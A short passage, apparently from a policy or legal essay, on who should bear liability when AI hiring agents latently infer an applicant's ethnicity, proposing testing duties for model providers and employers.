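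In the accountant's case, the employer would list ethnicity as something the system may not infer. If one agent wrote "probably Nigerian" in a summary and another used the summary to rank candidates, the record would show which company's agent was at fault. But a latent inference produces no entry, so the record would look the same whether or not ethnicity had played a part. Duties based on such records therefore work only when an inference is explicit enough to find and log.

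For latent inferences, it would be better to give each company the duties only it can perform. The provider can test and edit the model's activations, and can let auditors run many paired applications. The employer can remove unnecessary clues and test its actual prompt on realistic applications. If a paired test reveals a gap, the employer should be responsible for the decisions, because it chose to make them this way and can stop. It should be able to recover its losses from the provider if the provider concealed test results or refused the access needed to find the problem. The accountant could then bring her claim against the employer without first proving which company's software inferred her ethnicity.
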